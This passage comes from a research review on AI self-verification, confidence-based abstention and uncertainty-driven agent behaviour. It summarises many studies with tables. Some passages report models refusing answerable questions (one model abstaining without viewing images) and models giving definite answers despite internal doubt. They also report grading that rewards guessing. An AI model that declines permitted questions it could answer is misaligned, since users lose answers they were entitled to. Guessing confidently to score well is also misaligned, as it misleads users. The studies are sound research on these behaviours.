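- They also did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b would have done by answering the original questions itself. If it would have done better, there would be little reason to use it only as a checker.
- All the questions were mathematical and the solvers were small. In a separate test of larger solvers on GSM8K, the best possible choice among four samples would have improved on the majority vote by only 2.1 points.

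### Approving one's own mistakes

Jin and colleagues' experiment on medical images helps distinguish a model's general weakness at checking answers from a bias toward its own errors. Six open vision-language models, which process images and text, answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers.

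The averages in the main comparison imply that the models approved about 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. Right answers were therefore only about 1.15 times as likely to be approved as wrong ones, so an approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

To test for bias, Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. They adjusted for differences in how readily the models approve answers and how convincing their errors are. The odds of approving a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judging model had written it. At those ratios, a model that approves 50% of other models' wrong answers would approve about 70% to 90% of its own.

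Hiding the original answer doesn't remove this problem. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. When the researchers replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, the models still approved 66.4% of the wrong answers they had approved before and 70.4% of the right ones. Their verdicts therefore depended only partly on the image, and that dependence barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

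False approvals do more harm when a model uses them as feedback. After five rounds of answering and checking, the model still gave and approved a wrong answer to 66.9% to 96.0% of the questions it had first got wrong, depending on the dataset. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of these. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop introduced more errors than it corrected.

Medical images are unusually hard. In a smaller comparison, models approved wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. The main results come from fairly small models, so the approval rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

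### Tests that an answer could fail

The repair that Jin and colleagues propose, MirageCheck, tries to give image questions something like the substitution test for equations. It applies only to answers that the model has already approved:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it describes the smallest visual difference that would decide between them.
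2. In a new conversation, the model examines the image for that difference without seeing either answer.
3. The model then sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and decides which one the observation supports. The first answer keeps its approval only if the evidence supports it.

If the first answer places a lesion in the upper part of a lung and the second places it in the lower part, the model would next report only the lesion's location. The second answer helps determine what to test but doesn't count as a vote. But if both answers contain the same error, there may be no useful difference to test.

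MirageCheck lowered the average approval rate for wrong answers to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the strongest alternative. Jin and colleagues report a reduction of 14.6 points, but these averages differ by 19.4 points. The published averages imply that MirageCheck also lowered the approval rate for right answers, from about 84% with ordinary self-checking to about 62%. The likelihood ratio rose only from about 1.15 to 1.6, similar to the ratio for the solver that checked its own answers on GSM8K.

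In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. It prevented the loss that ordinary self-checking caused but produced no real gain.

Outside tools can provide stronger tests because they don't have to rely on the model's own judgment. A calculator can check arithmetic, a database can confirm a date, and software tests can run a program on cases with known results. The experiment by Ma and Zhang described earlier fixed some wrong answers without breaking any right ones by replacing a vote only when at least six of eight programs agreed.

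A tool can check only what the model gives it. If the model misunderstands a word problem and writes the wrong equation, substituting the answer back in will confirm only that it solves that equation. Software tests can likewise miss errors in cases they don't cover.

### Training models to check

Training can improve a model's ability to check its own answers, but learning to solve problems doesn't automatically teach it to judge solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

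The table shows how accurately each version judged solutions written by another model, and its average accuracy when solving problems from six sets.

| Model size | Judging, untrained (%) | Judging, trained to solve (%) | Judging, trained to judge (%) | Solving, trained to solve (%) | Solving, trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
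| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training on judgments alone made the models about as good at solving problems as training on solutions did. It also made their answers much shorter. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per answer, compared with 4,458 for the version trained to solve problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to check its work when an error was likely and to skip checks that would change nothing. In a separate test, models trained to judge recovered better from mistakes that the researchers had inserted into the models' reasoning.

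Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for the smallest and largest models, raising their accuracy to 22.7% and 40.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% with this method, almost the same as with training on judgments alone.

Trained judgments also slightly improved voting. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding them to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. On Minerva, they made no difference, whereas the untrained model's judgments lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 10.7%.

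Even the best of these judges was far from reliable. If the 7-billion-parameter model judged correct and incorrect solutions with the same 69.5% accuracy, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 69.5/30.5, or about 2.3. Under the rule from Agrawal and colleagues, that would break a tie but not overturn a 3–1 vote on GSM8K. Chen's team tested only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the benefit may differ for larger models.

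This training works by adding information that the model lacks when it checks itself. Chen's team used reference answers to mark each judgment, while Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, rely partly on a stronger model. They first train a vision-language model on examples of reasoning with checks and corrections. The stronger model then compares several of the vision-language model's attempts at each problem, and further training favors the better ones. This improved accuracy on visual mathematics problems, but the stronger model's mistakes could also enter the training data.

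Formal verification tests reasoning against the rules of logic instead of relying on another model's opinion. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses a formal checker during reinforcement learning and traces which verified steps support the final answer, so that correct but irrelevant steps don't count toward the proof. The method improved answer accuracy across three sets of logic questions and four models. A formal checker can show that a conclusion follows from the premises it is given, but not that those premises correctly represent the original question.

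## Declining to answer

When a system can't determine whether an answer is right by searching or checking, it can still withhold the answer. Under the formula in the first section, declining is never better than answering unless wrong answers are penalized. Whether a system should decline therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how many right answers the system would withhold to avoid that harm.

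### Three reasons to decline

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the information to answer, because the question has no answer, or because answering would do harm. Confidence signals are best suited to the first case, since they estimate the chance that an answer is right.

They work less well for unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model that assumes 20 kilograms will calculate 100 mg and may have high confidence in the arithmetic. To detect the missing information, a loop needs a separate check such as P(Sufficient), described earlier.

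A model's confidence in its answer is no guide to whether it should decline a harmful request. Accurate instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than mistaken ones, so high confidence is no reason to give them. A model can also be uncertain whether a request is harmful, but none of the signals described so far measures that uncertainty.

There is little evidence on how abstaining out of doubt interacts with refusing harmful requests. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as different behaviors but links abstention to safety. Adding an abstention vector to the models' activations made four of five models abstain on 94–99% of answerable questions. Subtracting it made all five directly answer 78–92% of unanswerable questions. These figures come from ordinary questions, so they don't show that doubt about an answer helps a model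 recognize a harmful request.

A model can abstain because it lacks knowledge or because its answers conflict across viewpoints. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" Several commercial models answered "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel, although the question doesn't mention fiction. Repeated samples might all give this answer, so the proposed method instead has the model answer from several viewpoints, such as history and literature, and measures how far the answers differ in meaning. The system abstains and explains the conflict if the answers differ widely, and abstains for lack of knowledge if they cluster around "I don't know". This takes several chains of thought per viewpoint, and a user may get no answer to a question merely because it can be approached in different ways.

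### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to 3, and 90% to 9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty and the expected score is *p*, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

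Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to guess because developers train and select them by scores that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give it fewer points than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

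The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), measures what this kind of grading leaves out. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it scores higher on accuracy despite making almost four times as many mistakes. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Declining had therefore reduced its right answers by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points. This is better than guessing if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-4o did much worse in the four-phase experiment described earlier, where declining reduced its right answers by more than its wrong ones.

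The researchers also tested a simple control loop on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, and the system abstains if the model judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in the table follow from the published scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Right, without and with the loop (%) | Wrong, without and with the loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 |
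| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 |

The loop prevented about two to four wrong answers for each right answer it withheld, yet it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who adopted it would therefore fall in an accuracy ranking, even though users would see fewer mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that models can limit their guessing to questions without a penalty. With a stated penalty of 1, the loop raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the loop, worse than if they had never answered.

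This experiment shows which scoring rule favors a cautious system, but not that grading made the models guess. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grading more directly. They trained three small and medium-sized models either with a reward of zero for both mistakes and abstentions, or with a penalty for mistakes. On two sets of questions, the models trained with the penalty scored 0.13 to 0.45 higher under a rule that penalized mistakes. An advantage was likely because they had trained for nearly the same rule, but the size of the gap shows how strongly the reward can affect guessing.

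### The risk-coverage curve

A threshold sets one balance between answering and abstaining. Researchers compare systems across all thresholds by plotting risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage. In this invented example, a calibrated model answers 100 questions, 20 at each of the confidence levels 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30.

| Answer if confidence exceeds | Coverage | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Risk | Right answers withheld | Total score with a penalty of 3 |
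|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 66 | 34 | 34% | 0 | −36 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 60 | 20 | 25% | 6 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 50 | 10 | 17% | 16 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 36 | 4 | 10% | 30 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 47 | 16 |

The total score peaks at a threshold of 0.75, which matches the answering rule's threshold for a penalty of 3. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 avoids six wrong answers but withholds 14 right ones, so it raises the score only because each wrong answer loses three points.

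If the model abstained at random, risk would stay at about 34% at every coverage. If it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, risk would be zero up to a coverage of 66%. A smaller area under the curve means a system is closer to this ideal overall. But two systems with the same area can differ in risk at the coverage a user needs, so the curve itself is more informative.

### Questions that have no answer

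AbstentionBench tests whether models recognize questions they shouldn't answer directly. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or lack key details, and others concern matters that are unknown, subjective or too recent for the model. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems. A small model judged whether each response counted as abstention and matched human labels 88% of the time.

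Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mainly measuring recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger barely changed average recall.

Reasoning training made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one called s1, abstained 24% less on average than the non-reasoning models they were built from, though this figure covers only those two pairs, not all 20 models. Giving s1 more tokens to reason with raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The chains of thought often contained expressions of doubt, but the models still gave definite answers.

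Models rarely abstained on answerable questions in these tests. A prompt that described when to abstain led them to abstain on a larger share of the questions that called for it, with few more unwarranted abstentions.

Some of these weaknesses persist in similar tests from 2026. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six vision-language models 6,069 images with instructions for a robot. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, at 39.0%. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an object missing from the scene, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. In the GPT-5.4 family, model size had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning effort lowered it, as it did for s1.

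### Models that decline too much

Other recent models recognize missing evidence well but also decline questions they could answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about land changes from satellite images. On 12 questions with insufficient evidence, each asked three times, ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, and GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36.

GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on recognition questions, all of which had answers. In 95% of the runs where it abstained, it had not viewed an image. On the recognition questions that required a map, its abstention and accuracy rates can be compared with those of GPT-6 Sol, which was more willing to answer.

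| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 1 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 20 | 8 |

Astra was right 98.0% of the time when it answered, but its users received far fewer right answers. Users don't know this, because an abstention after two tool calls looks the same as one after a thorough search. Looking at the images first would probably have been the better intervention.

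*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) measures how much abstention depends on whether a right answer is available. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right option present and then with a wrong option in its place. With the right option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, and the Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

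A model is sometimes justified in abstaining even when the correct option is present, because it may be unable to identify it. But abstention rates differed far more between models than they did when the correct option was removed. A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless the model also answers most answerable ones.

### When information is missing

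In medicine, a confident answer to an incomplete question can harm a patient. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%.

GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with stated confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Software that withheld answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 or lower would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 31% of GPT-4o's. With that software, GPT-5 would thus have been safer than GPT-4o, even though it abstained less on its own.

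That loop would also have withheld many right answers. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time and its average stated confidence was only 0.81, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have blocked a large share of its answers. The clinician would then have to find the answer elsewhere, and the patient might have to wait.

The test is also flawed because the researchers removed the correct option but left the clinical facts in place. The information was therefore often sufficient, and "none of the above" would have described the situation better. A model that picked the closest remaining option may have been following the usual practice in exams. In a separate test that included the correct option, warnings that clinical details might be missing barely changed GPT-5's confidence. No details were missing in that test either, so the stable confidence isn't clearly a failure.

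A retrieval system lacks the information it needs whenever its search returns the wrong passages. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents CERTA, a system that measures how similar the question, the retrieved passage and the draft answer are in meaning. It puts the average similarity into a second prompt as a certainty score, with an instruction to be honest about certainty. When certainty is low, the user can have the system reply "I don't know", answer as usual or fall back on the model's own memory.

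The researchers report that CERTA helps identify uncertain answers and reduces excessive agreement with users. But similarity is weak evidence that a passage answers the question. A passage may score nearly as high after someone deletes the one sentence that contains the answer, because the rest is still about the same subject. A useful passage in unfamiliar wording may score low and deprive the user of a right answer. The test can't show how often that happens, because it has only 90 items and most of its questions concern preferences, morals or other matters without a clear answer.

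### Answering a problem that looks unsolvable

The doubts that reasoning models express in their chains of thought on AbstentionBench suggest that they sometimes detect a problem with a question and then ignore it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

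The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99, and solved the altered problem. At other times they kept returning to the missing fact until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted this repetitive reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the cases.

The researchers also trained probes on activations from 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end. This shows that the activations contain information about solvability, but the model may not use it. The probes may also pick up traces of how the researchers altered the problems. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the word "knowingly".

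The information is still useful. Liu and colleagues propose a fix in which software monitors the probe during reasoning and steers the model toward abstaining when the problem looks unsolvable.

| Model | Abstains on unsolvable problems, before and after (%) | Right on solvable problems, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9, 60.9 | 62.0, 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1, 73.9 | 69.7, 67.3 |
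| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0, 74.3 | 70.4, 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2, 75.3 | 60.9, 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2, 78.2 | 66.6, 65.0 |

Stopping the reasoning early with Dynasor, described earlier, also increased abstention, but it lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on solvable problems by 7.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for the probe.

The extra caution means fewer correct answers on solvable problems, so whether it helps overall depends on how common unsolvable problems are. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe gained 52.8 points on unsolvable problems and lost 2.5 on solvable ones. If fewer than about one problem in 22 were unsolvable, the probe would lose more right answers than it gained correct abstentions.

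### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers with a threshold. Terven and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen3-14B, using factual questions and the answering rule above with every score multiplied by 1 − *t*. The filter computed P(True), rescaled it using 500 questions with known answers, and released an answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. To train the model to abstain, the researchers used four variants of reinforcement learning.

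They also built a selector by training a separate copy of the model to judge whether an answer was right, using the original model's 8,000 answers to 2,000 training questions. The table averages results over thresholds of 65% and 85%. Its shares are calculated from the published coverage and risk.

| System | TriviaQA: right / wrong / withheld (%) | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open: right / wrong / withheld (%) | NQ-Open score |
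|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3 / 34.1 / 20.6 | −0.141 | 14.8 / 42.3 / 42.9 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 21.5 / 6.1 / 72.4 | 0.009 | 5.1 / 4.9 / 90.0 | −0.023 |
| Filter using P(True) | 15.6 / 4.6 / 79.8 | 0.024 | 3.9 / 6.8 / 89.3 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 / 4.5 / 69.1 | 0.042 | 5.4 / 4.1 / 90.5 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 |

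On TriviaQA, the selector released almost 11 points more correct answers than the filter and about as many wrong ones. It still withheld at least 19 points of correct answers that the model had produced. Exact-match grading counted some correct answers as wrong because they were worded differently, but a partial review by hand barely changed the selector's lead.

Because the selector is itself a trained model, its success suggests that training was more useful in this experiment for judging answers than for changing how the model answers, not that thresholds work better than training. The four reinforcement-learning variants differed inconsistently across three repeated runs, and each used only 504 questions. The method also had a weak learning signal. It compared each response's score with the average of the others sampled for the same question. If none of the responses declined to answer,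 a higher threshold lowered every score by the same amount and left the comparison unchanged.

None of these systems did better than a system that always abstains on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The selector's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for P(True), but 43.0% of the answers it released were wrong. The researchers had calibrated its scores on TriviaQA, and the probabilities were too high for the new questions.

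### Learning from the model's own doubt

Labeling answers as right or wrong is expensive, and a confidence signal might replace the labels. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested this on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

1. The model answers each training question, and the software records the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.
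2. The software replaces the least confident answers with "I'm not sure" and keeps the others, right or wrong.
3. The model trains on the result.

A second version of each model was trained with labels to say "I'm not sure" wherever its original answer was wrong. At similar coverage, the researchers found no clear difference in risk between the two versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, 44.5% of the answers were wrong before training, compared with 16.4% after training without labels and 14.9% after training with them. For the other five models, the version trained without labels had slightly lower risk. The researchers trained each version only once, so they could have missed small differences.

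Training the models harder on their doubtful answers, without teaching them to abstain, brought no improvement, so the gain seems to come from declining. But the models trained without labels answered only 8% to 38% of the questions, and they gave fewer right answers overall. Assuming the untrained models answered every question, the share of all questions answered correctly fell from about 55% to 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 34% to about 7% for Qwen3-4B. Across the six models, training prevented between 1.6 and 4 wrong answers for each right answer lost. Asaria and colleagues give a ratio of about seven to one, which probably comes from a setting where the models answered a larger share of the questions.

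The loss also falls unevenly. Wrong answers were two to three times as common for the least popular subjects as for the most popular, and the trained models dealt with obscure subjects mainly by abstaining. People who ask about little-known subjects would therefore get the fewest answers, even when the model would have been right.

A threshold outside the model could use the same signal without training, and a developer could adjust it for each application. Training removes the need for access to token probabilities once the model is finished, but it builds in one level of caution. It also teaches the model to keep giving every wrong answer it gave confidently, because the method treats those answers as safe.

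## Agents that spend more effort when in doubt

An agent works in steps: the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes into the prompt for the next choice. Withholding an answer changes nothing else, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may already have booked the flight and not the hotel. A confidence signal can make the agent put more effort into a step when confidence is low, but this sometimes makes the outcome worse.

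### What changes over many steps

An early mistake affects what the agent sees later. If a shopping agent searches for the wrong kind of shoe, every later page shows the wrong shoes, and the agent may choose among them with high confidence. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in agents that operate a computer through screenshots, which can misread the screen and then reason confidently from a false premise.

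Confidence in each step also doesn't determine confidence in the whole run. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the run. If failures are independent, the run succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the steps always fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it succeeds half the time. The confidence in each step could be perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

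Lin and colleagues found that multiplying the model's confidence in each step overestimated success on short chains of questions, because the model was overconfident at each step. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, failures tended to occur together, so multiplying the actual success rates of the steps underestimated success.

A score that combines an agent's step confidences can also predict success well even if the confidences themselves are uninformative. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) used a score based on the product of GPT-5.1's step confidences to predict which ALFWorld runs would succeed. The score's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, so the score could do well just by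 reflecting length.

An agent in doubt can intervene in several ways:

- It can simulate alternatives by trying several actions in a copy of its environment and keeping the best.
- It can ask the user, which helps if the request is ambiguous but not if the user lacks the answer too.
- It can call a tool, for example to look up a fact or test a program it has written.
- It can hand the decision over to a person or a stronger model.

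An agent should hand a decision to an expert if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 100, the agent errs 20% of the time and the expert errs 5% of the time. The agent's expected loss is then 20 and the expert's is 5, so the agent should hand over if asking adds a loss of 10, but not if it adds 20. Waiting may make it clearer whether the agent needs help, but the agent could meanwhile make a mistake that the expert can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

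### When high entropy predicts harm

Most triggers for extra computation are based on the assumption that an agent has the most to gain at the steps where it is most uncertain. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, using three small models on six tasks. The extra computation was simulation. On four of the tasks, the software ran each of five candidate actions five times for three steps and chose the action with the highest average reward. On the other two, it tried three complete programs or three complete sequences of actions.

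The researchers compared the simulated choice with the agent's own action from the same saved state. They calculated the Spearman correlation between token entropy and the benefit of simulating. This correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means simulation tended to help more where entropy was higher.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
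| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | −0.327 | 0.184 | −0.346 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | −0.119 | −0.156 | 0.428 |
| APPS (programming problems) | 0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| WebShop (a simulated online store) | 0.133 | 0.335 | 0.287 |
| TextWorldExpress (household text games) | −0.290 | – | – |
| Plancraft (crafting items in a game) | −0.016 | – | −0.176 |

The dashes mark cases with too little variation to calculate a correlation. Only on WebShop did the correlation have the same clear direction for all three models. On FEVER, high entropy was a reason for Llama to simulate but a reason for Phi not to. Differences in the models' entropy scales can't explain this, because the correlation depends only on how the values rank within each model.

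The evidence for some reversals is weaker. For Phi on HotpotQA, the ordinary linear correlation was too small to distinguish from zero, so the 0.184 is uncertain. Even where the correlation is negative, simulating at high entropy may still help, but less than at low entropy.

### Two kinds of uncertain state

Li and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two kinds of state. In a decision-difficult state, the agent has several workable options, such as different ways to write a program. Entropy is high because the agent is choosing among them, and simulation can find the best one. In an intervention-unsuitable state, the agent lacks what it needs to choose better, often because a fact is missing or an earlier observation was misleading. Simulation then starts from the same poor information, and the agent must take the action that scored best, even if the simulation was misleading.

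Let *q* be the share of intervention-unsuitable states. If benefit rises with entropy at a rate β in decision-difficult states and falls at a rate α in the others, the overall correlation is roughly

ρ ≈ β − (α + β)*q*.

The correlation changes sign when *q*, the share of intervention-unsuitable states, passes β/(α + β). For example, with β = 0.4 and α = 0.6, the correlation is 0.2 when *q* is 20%, zero at 40% and −0.3 at 70%. This share depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may know a fact that another has to find.

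No function of uncertainty alone can separate states where simulation helps from states where it hurts. Suppose two states both have an entropy of 1.5, but simulation would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points in one and lower it by 20 in the other. A rule based only on entropy has to make the same decision in both. Recalibrating the entropy or using a more complicated function of it doesn't change this. Li and colleagues prove that no such rule can match or beat the unaided agent in every setting, although their proof has to exclude the rule that never simulates. It also assumes that both kinds of state exist and can have the same entropy.

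The experiments support this account only in part. When the researchers gave the agent the correct evidence for HotpotQA questions, the correlation rose from −0.041 to 0.311, as predicted. Restricting the evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it rose to 0.119. The starting value was also far from the −0.327 in the main experiment with the same model. In another test, the correlation was lower in the late steps of a run than in the early ones on four of five tasks, which fits the idea that agents settle the open choices first and are left with missing information.

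### Learning the direction from paired trials

The proposed remedy, DIAL, learns separately for each model and task which features predict that simulation will help:

1. The agent works through 50 practice tasks. At each step, the software decides at random, with a probability of 50%, whether to run a trial.
2. In each trial, the software tries the simulated choice and the agent's own action from the same saved state. It records whether the simulated choice did better.
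3. A language model suggests five features specific to the task, such as whether the page mentions a price. The software adds these to general features, including entropy, the step number and the number of available actions.
4. A logistic regression gives each useful feature a positive or negative weight and drops the rest. In use, the agent simulates when the predicted chance of a benefit exceeds 50%.

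The random trigger matters because data collected only at high entropy would contain no low-entropy steps for comparison. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B, including those for a version of DIAL with the sign of every weight reversed.

| Task | Never simulate (%) | Always simulate (%) | DIAL (%) | Reversed DIAL (%) | Tokens DIAL saved against always simulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
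| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 58.2 | 25% |
| FEVER | 37.0 | 59.8 or 99.8 | 49.8 | 13.0 | 8% |
| WebShop | 7.2 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.6 | 55% |
| APPS | 60.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 28% |
| TextWorldExpress | 67.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 16% |
| Plancraft | 29.8 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 20.5 | 41% |

The paper gives both figures for always simulating on FEVER without explaining the difference. Reversing the weights lowered scores by 23 to 37 points on HotpotQA, FEVER and WebShop, but by only 2.5 to 2.8 points on the other three tasks. By these figures, the reversed trigger did worse than never simulating only on FEVER and Plancraft, although Li and colleagues describe a trigger that points the wrong way as worse than doing nothing. On the other four tasks it beat never simulating, so it mainly missed chances to help.

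Agents that always simulated did better than those that never did on five of the six tasks, so DIAL's clearest benefit was saving computation. On Plancraft, where simulation hurt performance, DIAL still simulated often enough to score 6.5 points below the unaided agent. Compared with six other triggers and fixed budgets, DIAL had or tied for the highest success rate in 17 of 18 model-task combinations, though four of its leads were half a point or less.

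Entropy contributed little to these results, so DIAL did more than correct its direction. On four tasks, entropy predicted a benefit from extra effort with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56, whereas several features together reached 0.74 to 0.92. The step number was the strongest single feature on four of the six tasks.

The simulations also ranked actions by the environment's own reward, an advantage few real agents have. An agent about to send an email, for example, can't send five versions and keep the one that gets the best reply.

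### Asking the user

An agent can't learn from simulation which color of shirt a user wants, so Matsnev's method has it report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that its next action will make progress. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification when request uncertainty reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

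To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld. For example, "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about such a task, it received the full request and continued. Five models attempted 100 tasks from each set. The F1 score here combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it asked about.

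Average F1 was 0.46 on WebShop and 0.68 on ALFWorld with the separate score for the request, compared with 0.21 and 0.50 with a single confidence score that the agent could see in its history. The new prompt also gave much fuller instructions on when a request was incomplete, so the separate score may not account for all of the improvement.

These scores are also less impressive than they look. An agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67 when half of the requests are incomplete. The models correctly decided whether to ask 49% of the time on average on WebShop, which is about chance, and 68% of the time on ALFWorld.

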